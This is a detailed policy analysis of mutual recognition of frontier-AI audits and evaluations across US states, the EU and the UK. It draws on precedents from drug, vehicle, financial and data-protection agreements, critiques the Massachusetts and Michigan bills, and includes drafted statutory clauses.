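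The US and EU never fully implemented the 1998 annex on drug factories either, but a second attempt succeeded. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) describes the steps. In 2012 Congress let the FDA share some trade secrets about drug factories with foreign governments, if it first certified that those governments could protect the secrets. In 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe the EU's audits of its own members' inspectorates. Those audits use 78 indicators, based on those of an international scheme with more than 50 member regulators.

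The FDA then reviewed each country separately, although the same EU law applies in all of them. It read sample inspection reports, conflict-of-interest rules and inspectors' training records. It assessed whether each regulator was "capable", which did not require procedures identical to its own.

The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) dates the start of recognition to 1 November 2017. The last member state qualified for human medicines on 11 July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was signed. From that day, European importers could stop retesting most American medicines that had passed the required tests in the United States. Veterinary medicines followed between May 2023 and May 2026. Human vaccines are still outside the working arrangement.

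The agreement covers inspections and leaves the approval of medicines to each side. Each side can still inspect any factory at any time and can respond differently to the same inspection report. Before 2017, both sometimes inspected the same well-run factory in the same year. The agreement has saved inspectors' time, and the FDA now sends those inspectors to riskier sites, though it has set no target for how many foreign inspections it relies on.

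### Accepting another country's rules

Australia and New Zealand went further with the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement, which began in May 1998. Goods that can legally be sold in one country can generally be sold in the other, even if they don't meet the second country's standards. The arrangement also lets people in most registered occupations, though not doctors, work in both countries. Australian states had already applied the same principle among themselves for five years, so officials knew roughly what to expect.

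Even these two close neighbours exempted dangerous goods from their arrangement, including firearms, hazardous substances, medicines and road vehicles. A government can also ban any other product for up to 12 months on health, safety or environmental grounds while ministers decide whether to write a common standard. The two countries tried to set up a joint medicines regulator but gave up in 2014. A rule about catastrophic risk would almost certainly be exempted too, so the arrangement is a poor model for frontier AI, even if it works well for ordinary goods.

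Under the 1958 UN agreement on vehicles, countries write rules together before they recognize each other's approvals. When a country that has adopted the UN regulation on headlamps, for example, tests and approves a type of headlamp, every other country that has adopted that regulation must accept the approval. Countries can choose which of the more than 150 regulations to apply. The United States has never joined, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and its regulators issue no approvals to exchange. It signed a separate agreement in 1998 that produces common technical rules without mutual recognition.

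Two of the regulations, on cybersecurity and software updates, have been in force since 2021 and deal with products that change after approval. The authority first certifies the manufacturer's management system for up to three years, then approves each type of vehicle. If a later update affects a feature that the approval covered, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. Frontier AI needs checks on both the company and the product, as well as a rule about which updates reopen the approval.

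In 2004 the EU and the United States took a similar approach to ships' equipment. Their *Agreement between the European Community and the United States of America* (2004) includes an article on the equivalence of technical regulations, which the two sides had deliberately left out of their 1998 agreement. They could include it because both already applied the same international conventions on safety at sea.

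### One-sided findings

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States imposed new rules on dealers in swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments tied to things like interest rates. Many of the dealers were foreign banks with similar rules at home. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) therefore allowed *substituted compliance*, under which a bank satisfies an American rule by following a comparable foreign one. In December 2013 it accepted some of the rules of Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It compared the rules category by category, so a bank might follow its home rules on risk management and American rules on reporting. The banks stayed registered with the CFTC, which could still act against them.

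One-sided recognition of foreign rules suits frontier AI because a regulator can accept a foreign reporting rule and reject a foreign rule on safeguards. But governments can also use it as a bargaining chip. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a broader treaty, although nothing suggests that Swiss supervision had got worse.

Courts can also strike down recognition decisions. Under EU data-protection law, companies can send personal data freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has found *adequate*. In 2000 the Commission accepted Safe Harbour, a scheme in which American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck the decision down in October 2015 because US authorities had wide access to the data and Europeans had no legal remedy. In July 2020 it also struck down the Commission's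 2016 replacement, Privacy Shield, finding that American surveillance law still went too far and that the official who handled complaints was not an independent tribunal.

More than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield, and the ruling that struck it down gave them no grace period. The European Commission adopted a third decision on data transfers to the United States in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French member of parliament who had challenged it appealed.

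The two schemes failed because of parts of American law that companies could not change, even though the companies had mostly done what the schemes required. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it recognised a foreign audit without checking whether the foreign government could read the files, order the auditor to stay silent or suddenly cancel the duty.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

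| Condition | Where it made the difference | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides check against the same standard | Vehicles, ships' equipment, drug factories | No agreed standard for a competent evaluation |
| The regulator has legal power to rely on foreigners | The FDA could share trade secrets; OSHA resisted relying on others' checks | No state law gives its agency express power to accept a foreign audit |
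| Each side has examined the other's inspectors | Drug factories | No government has formally assessed another's evaluators |
| Recognition covers a narrow task | Inspections, but not approval of medicines | Possible for process audits and incident forms |
| Officials can inspect for themselves or suspend | All the lasting agreements | Easy to draft |
| The finding rests on stable foreign law | Its absence sank both data schemes | US federal law is unsettled |

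American states also face a constitutional obstacle. They cannot make treaties, and they need Congress's consent for agreements with foreign powers, though courts have not applied this requirement to every arrangement. Since 2014, California and Quebec have accepted each other's permits to emit greenhouse gases. The federal government sued in 2019, and a federal trial court upheld the arrangement in 2020, partly because each side remained free to change or end its own programme. A state could probably agree to accept European evaluations on the same terms, and it could certainly accept them through a unilateral finding under its own statute.

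### One audit for Illinois and Brussels?

Two frontier AI regimes already call for outside checks. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, and the European Code has its signatories bring in outside evaluators to test their models.

| | Illinois audit | External evaluation under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Whether the company followed the state's rules on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements | What the model can do, for each systemic risk |
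| How often | Every year | With the risk assessment for each model |
| Independence | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other; pay cannot depend on the result | Evaluators must be independent and adequately qualified |
| Exceptions | None | The model is as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model; or the company searched and found no qualified evaluator |
| Who gets the full result | The developer; the state gets a redacted report | The AI Office, through the Model Report |
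| What the public sees | A summary and the redacted report, within 30 days | A summary, in some cases |

The Code's second exception gives a public call of 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search for evaluators. A company that uses the exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means a European file may contain no outside evaluation. A state that accepted European files in place of an audit would have to exclude files that lack an outside evaluation.

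The text from the Illinois General Assembly prescribes the report in some detail. The auditor must describe:

- whether the developer substantially complied;
- any material departures from the rules, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements;
- the company's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible and whether they have enough authority;
- who worked on the audit;
- how the auditor handles conflicts of interest, and any that its staff have;
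- the methods and the information the auditor reviewed.

The lead auditor must also sign it.

None of this requires the auditor to test a model, so the audit and the European evaluation assess different things and neither can replace the other.

However, a company could hire one organisation to do both jobs and write two reports from one set of files, since neither regime requires the outsider to be local. Suppose the company releases three models in a year and the four risks named in the Code apply to each. Europe could call for up to 12 external evaluations and Illinois for one audit. The Illinois auditor would need to know whether outsiders had assessed the models, how the company had reviewed the results and whether its public summary was accurate. The files from the European evaluations would contain much of this information.

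Two details of the Illinois act would complicate mutual recognition. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, but frontier AI has no equivalent body of standards. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". It allows payment for the audit, but an evaluator that also receives free computing credits from the developer, or sells it other services, might not know whether it qualifies as an auditor.

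Access to information is a bigger problem. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may ban note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. State officials receive a redacted report, so Illinois could not pass the full findings to EU regulators. The FDA agreement, by contrast, depends on regulators exchanging complete inspection reports.

The audit covers only the section of the act that contains the framework and publication duties. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor checks the company's plans for incidents but not whether it reported one on time. However, the act's clause on federal standards calls for audits of incident reporting. A second state should extend the audit to incident reports, partly because regulators elsewhere would find that part the easiest to reuse.

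### Who vouches for the auditors

Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a body from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a *notified body*, an organisation that certifies products under EU law, if it meets the same requirements or equivalent ones. But notified bodies certify *high-risk* systems, such as some medical and biometric products. General-purpose models need no certificate, so an agreement under Article 39 would not help frontier developers. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate these models on its behalf, and nothing prevents it from choosing people who also audit for Illinois.

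Two international networks help countries trust each other's ordinary tests and certificates. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covers laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covers certifiers. They planned to merge from January 2026. National accreditation bodies assess laboratories and certifiers against common standards and then assess one another. Each accreditation body agrees to treat the others' accreditations as equal to its own, so a Japanese laboratory's report should carry the same weight in Brazil as a Brazilian one. These networks don't bind governments, which is why OSHA could ignore them.

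Before a mutual recognition network could help with frontier AI, it would need a written standard for what a competent evaluator does. The closest existing standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews that a company should have. Auditors can certify a company against it, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and sets requirements for the certifiers. Illinois could reasonably accept an ISO certificate as evidence about a company's internal governance.

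A country could not accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a model is safe. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about ISO 27001, an older standard that certifies how a company manages information security. ISO 27001 governs a company's processes, but AI rules must also address how a model behaves, and a model may act differently on inputs that nobody tried before certification. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 also sets its own objectives within the standard's structure, much as it does in a frontier AI framework. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality management standard for the AI Act's high-risk rules.

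*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why certifying the model itself is harder. Engineers test an aircraft part against a specification, but AI developers have no such specification and often no correct answer to score a model against. They settle for showing that the model is no worse than an existing system. Someone else may also update the model after the assessment. A certificate for a frontier model should therefore state the exact version, the safeguards switched on during testing and an expiry date.

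### Governments and outside evaluators test together

Government institutes have begun to build the shared experience that the FDA and its European counterparts had before 2017. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That November, when an international network of such institutes first met, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested a model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages, but the results of any of these tests did not bind regulators.

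Qiao and colleagues recommend that institutes first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, and only gradually explore recognising each other's results. Fewer than 40% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and fewer than 30% had them for exchanging risk information across borders. A worldwide agreement is therefore unrealistic for now, but one between three or four countries with strong institutes might be realistic. The EU–US drug agreement also grew country by country.

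Private evaluators have recently gained more access to AI companies than most governments have. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company within agreed limits. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

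These arrangements could make recognition easier, because METR will now see two rival developers from the inside and can compare them, which no regulator can yet do. But comparing these evaluators to bank examiners is too generous, because they depend on an agreement with the company they examine, while bank examiners work for a government and have legal powers. A legislature could fix this by giving auditors of covered developers a legal right to access and publication.

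### Shared protocols, and the case against them

A *protocol* here means a common specification for how to run a test and report the result. Wasi and colleagues argue that laws should define acceptable behaviour and technical standards should define how a company demonstrates it. They propose a machine-readable document that accompanies each AI system across borders. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. It spread without a treaty because the US government began asking its suppliers for it. Governments buy a great deal of AI, so they could ask for evaluation reports in the same way.

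Wasi and colleagues chose to measure bias, energy use and the origin of training data, which matter little for catastrophic risk. A protocol for frontier models would have to record the model version, the tools and computing budget it had during the test, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and who did the testing. Qiao and colleagues distinguish what a model can do by itself from the risk that remains once safeguards are on. Without this distinction, one country might report the first and another the second, and their officials would mistake the difference for a disagreement about the model.

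Critics can fairly object that the measurements aren't yet good enough for mutual recognition. Suppose a model's true success rate on a simulated cyberattack is 45%, and two competent laboratories each run ten attempts. Their results will differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, by chance alone. A regulator who saw six successes in one country and three in another could not tell whether chance or poor testing caused the difference. Running more attempts would solve this problem but cost more, and it would not help with biological weapons, where experts don't agree on which test to run.

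TACD, a coalition of European and American consumer organisations, raised different objections to the 1998 agreement. Its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) warned that such agreements tie the two sides' standards together and make them harder to improve. It also opposed handing public duties to private bodies in another country. The drug agreement suggests that governments can avoid much of this harm by sharing only the fact-finding. The objection to private bodies applies strongly to frontier AI, where nearly all the evaluators are private.

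Qualified evaluators are also scarce. If ten developers each needed as many embedded evaluators as Anthropic now has from METR, they would need 60 in total, and a country that insisted on using its own evaluators would compete for the same specialists. This scarcity favors recognition, which stretches a small workforce further, but it also makes recognition riskier, because one weak or compromised evaluator could mislead several governments at once.

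National security will limit mutual recognition even if measurement improves. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber weapons can contain dangerous details, and some draw on classified knowledge. Governments will share these tests only with close allies, if at all. Publishing the questions would also make the tests less reliable, because developers could train on them. AI institutes could partly address these problems by adopting the drug regulators' approach. They could exchange methods and conclusions under secrecy rules like the FDA's and keep the test questions to themselves.

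Cross-border recognition will take years even if governments start now. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, put it in months 36 to 60 of their plan for the public sector, after standards and verification systems. A legislature can still leave room for it in its first statute:

> (a) The Agency may accept an audit or evaluation made under the law of another State or country in place of the matching part of an audit under this Act, if the auditor meets this Act's requirements for independence and competence, the report names the model versions and methods it covers, and the Agency can read the full report and question the auditor.
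> (b) The Agency shall publish each acceptance and may suspend it at any time. Work that an auditor finished before a suspension remains valid unless the Agency finds a risk to public safety.

The most important phrase is "the matching part", which would let a state use a European evaluation as evidence of what a model can do and still send its own auditor to check whether the company kept its promises. Requiring the right to read the full report would rule out most Illinois audits until Illinois officials can obtain unredacted copies, so Illinois has a reason to change its rule before the first audits begin.

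## Adapting the text for a new state and a new country

Massachusetts and Michigan both have frontier AI bills pending, but the bills are based on different texts. The Massachusetts legislature's technology committee, which was considering a bill from Senator Barry Finegold, filed a near-copy of SB 53 nine days after Governor Newsom signed the original. Michigan's bill dates from June 2025, when California and New York were still working on drafts they later rewrote. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the three states' bills as they stood that summer, and all of them required a "safety and security protocol". California and New York have since replaced the protocol with the frontier AI framework, so Michigan's legislators are considering a bill similar to drafts that both states abandoned.

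Neither bill has much time left. Analysts usually cite S. 2630 as the Massachusetts text, but legislators are now negotiating a revised version. The state Senate put it into an economic development bill, S. 3228, as section 164 in July 2026, according to the *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026) from MAPC, Greater Boston's regional planning agency. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version has no AI provisions and that six legislators were still negotiating in early December. Bills that haven't reached the governor by 5 January expire, and *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that the House majority leader doubts all the outstanding ones will make it.

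Michigan's bill left one House committee in September 2025 and went to another a week later (LegiPlex, 2025). CSIS judged in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to approval, and it lapses when the state's two-year session ends this month. Both states may therefore need a bill text to refile in January.

| Test | Massachusetts S. 2630 | Massachusetts Senate text, July 2026 | Michigan H.B. 4668 |
|---|---|---|---|
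| Coverage | California's companies and models, but two definitions of an incident | Almost the same companies and models; more kinds of incident | Different companies, because the threshold is cost alone |
| Filing | California's documents would do, with a fourth office to receive them | Framework needs an eleventh topic; new risk report and outside evaluations | Its own protocol and a public report every 90 days; no routine filings with the state |
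| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million, as in New York and Illinois | Up to $1 million per violation, plus court orders |
| Survival | As exposed to Congress as the three enacted laws | Same | Same, though the power to seek emergency orders might survive |

### Massachusetts

S. 2630, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), follows SB 53 almost word for word but names the attorney general as the agency. The state therefore doesn't have to equip another office, but the same people read incident reports and sue over them, so companies will probably have litigators draft every report.

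Several of the bill's errors come from combining additions to three Californian codes into one chapter. The incident rules lost their own section number and are now part of section 2, along with the framework and the transparency report. Under the clause on federal standards, a developer that follows a designated federal rule complies with "this section". In California that section contains only incident reporting, but in S. 2630 it also contains the framework, so a developer could claim that following a federal reporting rule excused it from having a framework. A court would probably reject that claim, but keeping the incident rules in their own section would have prevented it.

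The chapter also contains both of California's definitions of "critical safety incident", the narrow one for developers and the wide one for employees, with no rule on which governs the duty to report. Employees may use "the hotline described in this section", but the section describes no hotline. The attorney general must consult MassCompute, a public computing cluster that the same bill only directs a consortium to plan. Another clause has the secretary of elder affairs certify revenue for an AI fund, presumably a leftover from the text for another trust fund.

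The Massachusetts Senate's redraft, *Senate No. 3178*, fixes most of these errors but introduces new ones. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version "not less than 30 days" after the change, where California requires publication within 30 days. Under the literal wording, a company that published at once would break the rule. The revenue test for large developers no longer specifies a year. The redraft also sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 or more casualties instead of more than 50. This change has almost no practical effect, but a judge may assume the legislature made it deliberately.

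Other changes look deliberate. The best one widens the incident definition, making theft of model weights reportable even if nobody is hurt, along with any loss of control that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Under the first addition, the state would have learned of the stolen-weights case within 15 days instead of after a patient had died. The second would arguably have covered the Hugging Face hack. But the Senate wrote both into the shared definition, so Massachusetts would count more incidents than its neighbours under the same name. These additions would be better in a separate category on the same form.

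The redraft also adds an eleventh topic that a framework must cover, how the company assesses whether its models can automate AI research and how that would affect the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic already have thresholds for this, so covering it should take them a few pages, which other states would accept too.

### Outside evaluations every few months

Senator Rush's amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), goes much further than any enacted state law. It has three parts:

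- a public risk report, updated at least every 180 days, that also covers unreleased models if the company uses them internally and they are materially more capable than its released ones;
- a yearly audit, which follows the Illinois text closely enough that one auditor could probably serve both states;
- an independent evaluation of the models themselves, for each category of catastrophic risk, at least every 120 days.

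Evaluators would publish their own reports and state whether they disagreed with the company's.

*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes how this split two companies that had both backed the Illinois law. Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI wants states to match Illinois, and its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators worry about.

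The amendment's text gives the delay argument little support, because it doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation or let the state use the findings to halt development. Fowler's complaint about inconsistency is stronger, but it would also count against the Illinois audit, which no other state required when Illinois adopted it. Like the audit, the evaluations add duties without contradicting any other state's, so a developer can still use one framework everywhere.

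The timetable does need work. Suppose a company publishes risk reports on day 0 and day 180, and the amendment requires an evaluation within 30 days of each. An evaluation on day 30 leaves 150 days until the next report, which is longer than the 120 days allowed. The company therefore needs another evaluation in between, which makes four a year, or 24 for six developers. The wording may mean only that the company must hire an evaluator within 30 days, in which case three a year could be enough. Putting both duties on a 120-day cycle would require three evaluations a year under either reading.

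Evaluations would also start too early. They are due to begin on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The attorney general has a year from the act's effective date to publish standards for who counts as a qualified evaluator, so the first evaluations could happen before the standards exist. Trade groups similarly objected that the Illinois audit had no certified auditors or agreed methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls that argument weak, but Illinois gave everyone until 2028. Massachusetts could fix this by starting the evaluations six months after the standards come out.

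### Michigan

Under the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), a company is a "large developer" if it has used at least $5 million of computing to develop a model and has spent at least $100 million on computing for its models in the past 12 months, both measured at market cloud prices. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold was set low to cover DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million, and the $100 million threshold was meant to cover the many earlier experiments that led to it.

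At the prices assumed earlier for cost thresholds, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a developer that crossed the other states' compute threshold would normally be covered in Michigan too. If prices halved, the same run would cost about $70 million, which would not be enough by itself to bring the developer under the law. A company that trained three models of 3×10^25 operations each in a year would spend about $125 million and be covered in Michigan, even though none of them would count as a frontier model anywhere else. The 12-month window is a bigger problem, because a company that trained one very large model and then paused would drop out of the law after a year, even if the model was still in use.

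Incident reporting is the bill's main gap. The developer's protocol must state under what conditions the company will report an incident and to whom, but a company could lawfully name its own board as the recipient. The bill should replace this provision with the shared reporting duty and Illinois's 72-hour deadline. Michigan would then need an office to receive the reports and an exemption for them from its public records law.

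The bill also has provisions that the enacted laws could use. The auditor must list each year every place where the protocol "was not stated clearly enough" to judge compliance, which is the best answer so far to the complaint that vague frameworks pass audits. The protocol must name the level of risk the company considers intolerable, and none of California's ten topics requires this. The attorney general can inspect unredacted documents on request and can ask a court to stop activities that pose an imminent critical risk.

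Michigan's employee protections follow local law too closely. The 90-day limit for suing and the maximum fine of $500 match the state's general whistleblower statute of 1980, but a $500 fine won't deter a company that spends $100 million a year on computing.

The Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* predicts that the audits and assessments would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. This would be a serious objection if the bill applied only to companies based in Michigan, but the bill has no such limit. A company that moved its offices but kept its Michigan customers could expect the state to keep enforcing the law against it.

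| Clause | Advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts: wrong dates, numbers and references | Correct | None in policy, but the negotiators must do it, because neither chamber can amend the text they agree |
| Massachusetts: 15-day incident deadline | Change to 72 hours from reasonable belief | Very little, since New York and Illinois will require it anyway |
| Massachusetts: wider list of incidents | Keep, as a separate category | One more line in the state's figures |
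| Massachusetts: outside evaluations | Keep, on one cycle and after the standards | A later start |
| Michigan: cost thresholds | Replace with 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Misses firms that spend heavily and earn little |
| Michigan: start dates of 1 January 2026 | Change | None; as written, developers would be in breach on the first day |
| Michigan: casualty figure of 100 | Change to more than 50 | Slightly wider risk assessments |
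| Michigan: public report every 90 days | Replace with a report on each release and a confidential quarterly summary | The public learns less about unreleased models |
| Michigan: whistleblower remedies | Replace with California's | Two sets of whistleblower rules in one state |
| Michigan: audit of unclear commitments, emergency court orders | Keep | Longer audits; a possible conflict with future federal emergency powers |

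If the Massachusetts negotiations fail, it would be better to refile the corrected Senate text than S. 2630. Michigan's sponsors would do better to start from the shared text and carry over the four provisions above that it lacks.

### A country with one parliament

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by early December 2026. A British drafter who began with SB 53 could keep most of its technical core: the definitions of foundation and frontier model, the rule for counting compute, the ten framework topics, the seven items in a transparency report and the system-card clause. The drafter could also keep the four kinds of incident, with the additions Massachusetts has made, but would have to drop almost everything outside that core.

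| In SB 53 | In a British act |
|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | A regulator, with the AI Security Institute as technical adviser |
| Murder, assault, extortion and theft | Plain descriptions of the conduct |
| $500 million in revenue; $1 billion in damage | About £350 million; about £750 million |
| Exemption from the Public Records Act | A ban on disclosure in the act itself |
| Whistleblower chapter in the Labor Code | The Employment Rights Act 1996, plus the anonymous internal channel |
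| Attorney general sues for up to $1 million | Regulator imposes the penalty, with an appeal to a tribunal |
| Lawful activity of the federal government | Lawful activity of the British government, and of any ally Parliament names |
| National security of the United States | National security of the United Kingdom or the United States |
| Designated federal incident standards | Listed foreign regimes |
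| Ban on city rules | A decision on the devolved legislatures |

Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a more natural choice of agency than the AI Security Institute because it already enforces the Online Safety Act against large American technology firms. The Institute has the expertise, but it is part of a government department and has no statutory powers over companies.

Although the UK has a single parliament, crimes are not defined the same way throughout the country, because Scotland has its own criminal law. In England, as in Illinois, hitting someone who never sees it coming is strictly a battery, but in Scotland it is an assault. If Parliament kept California's list of crimes, the same conduct could be treated differently in Glasgow and Carlisle. England also has no general crime of extortion, and its nearest offence is blackmail. New Zealand has one criminal code, so it could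 keep a list of offences more safely.

California's $500 million revenue threshold is about £385 million at $1.30 to the pound. Rounding up to £400 million would put the British threshold at $520 million, so a company with $510 million in revenue would be a large developer in California but not in Britain. A £350 million threshold would stay at or below California's until the pound reached about $1.43, though it would subject a few more companies to the heavier duties.

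Incident reports and internal-use summaries are easier to exempt from freedom of information requests in Britain than in the American states. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts anything that another statute forbids officials to disclose, and Scotland's separate act has a matching rule. A British drafter therefore only has to forbid officials to disclose these documents, without amending either act or citing a section number that may later change.

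The Employment Rights Act already protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety or a breach of a legal obligation, and it voids contract terms that would stop them from doing so. The government would need to add the new regulator to the official list of bodies that workers can report to. The UK version can omit California's rules on proof and injunctions, since employment tribunals have their own. Northern Ireland's separate legislation would need the same change.

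Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a developer with revenue of £10 billion, the maximum is £1 billion, hundreds of times the most that a US state could claim for one violation. The EU's 3% is a better figure to copy if a breach is to cost about the same in the UK and the EU.

*Federal references.* Replacing "United States" with "United Kingdom" throughout would cause trouble in the redaction rule. American developers will remove passages from their frameworks on US national security grounds, and if the British act recognised only British security, the same published document would comply with California's law but not with the British act. The clause should cover both countries' national security. An exclusion for "any federal or state law" can be changed to cover any law that binds the developer.

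*Other legislatures.* Councils have no general power to regulate AI developers, so a UK version would have little need for the ban on city rules. The Scottish Parliament is a harder case because it can legislate on anything the Scotland Act does not reserve to Westminster, and the act does not mention AI. Westminster could add frontier models to the reserved list, but by convention it would first seek the Scottish Parliament's consent. Acts of Parliament do not normally bind the Crown unless they provide for it, so a ministry that trained a frontier model would be exempt by default.

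### Reports already filed elsewhere

A British regulator would often be the fifth or sixth office to hear about an incident. The equivalence clauses in the three state laws would not help, because they cover only federal standards. The clause below is also more modest, because the developer still has to comply with the act, and officials accept a report it wrote for another government.

> (a) The Agency shall publish a list of jurisdictions whose incident reports it accepts. It may list a jurisdiction only if the law there requires reports of substantially the same events, keeps them confidential, and lets officials there answer the Agency's questions about them.
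> (b) A developer that has reported an incident in a listed jurisdiction need not write another report under this Act, but shall send the Agency a full copy of that report, and any later correction, by the deadline this Act sets for a report.
> (c) If the copy lacks a fact that this Act requires, the developer shall supply it within three days of a request.
> (d) A developer that sends the copy late, or not at all, has failed to report. A breach of the other jurisdiction's law is not in itself a breach of this Act.
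> (e) This section does not replace or delay a warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An agency is better suited than the legislature to list the jurisdictions whose laws are accepted, because it can review each foreign law and revise its decision. If the legislature named the jurisdictions in the act, the list would be out of date as soon as one of them amended its law. If the act automatically accepted any "similar" law, companies would have to guess which laws qualified, and courts would have to decide. AGORA's copy of SB 53 has the same arrangement for federal standards, and it requires the agency to withdraw a designation when the standard no longer qualifies.

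The receiving government's deadline has to govern, or a company could use California's 15-day deadline to avoid a 72-hour one. In the earlier case of the technician killed in a robotics laboratory, the first European report was due after ten days. A copy sent that day would be on time in a state with California's deadline, but a week late in Illinois. The developer could instead send the report it prepared for Illinois, if Illinois were on the list.

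A state or country adopting the text has to decide whether its own agency should get a copy of an incident report sent to another government. Without a copy, the agency would depend on the other government to pass on the warning, and California and Illinois may lack the power to do so. However, sending copies puts details of an unfixed weakness in more offices. An agency with poor security could ask for only the date, the type of incident and the other office's reference number, and read the full report at the other office.

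If the clause followed the federal clauses, a breach of another jurisdiction's law would also breach this act, and one missing field in a report could become a violation in each of ten states. Under paragraph (d), each government punishes only a failure to notify it. A false statement in the copy would still fall under the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The best objection to the clause is that it saves developers very little work. State reports are short and nearly identical, and the developer must still send something to every office by every deadline. Meanwhile, officials have to study other governments' laws, keep the list current and perhaps resist pressure to add a friendly state with a weak agency. The objection is right for American states for now, and a fourth state would gain more from adopting the common form. The case for the clause is stronger in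 Britain, where developers would otherwise have to complete a separate British form on top of the longer European one. It is also stronger while an incident is still unfolding, because engineers who correct one document instead of several are less likely to leave an old error in place.
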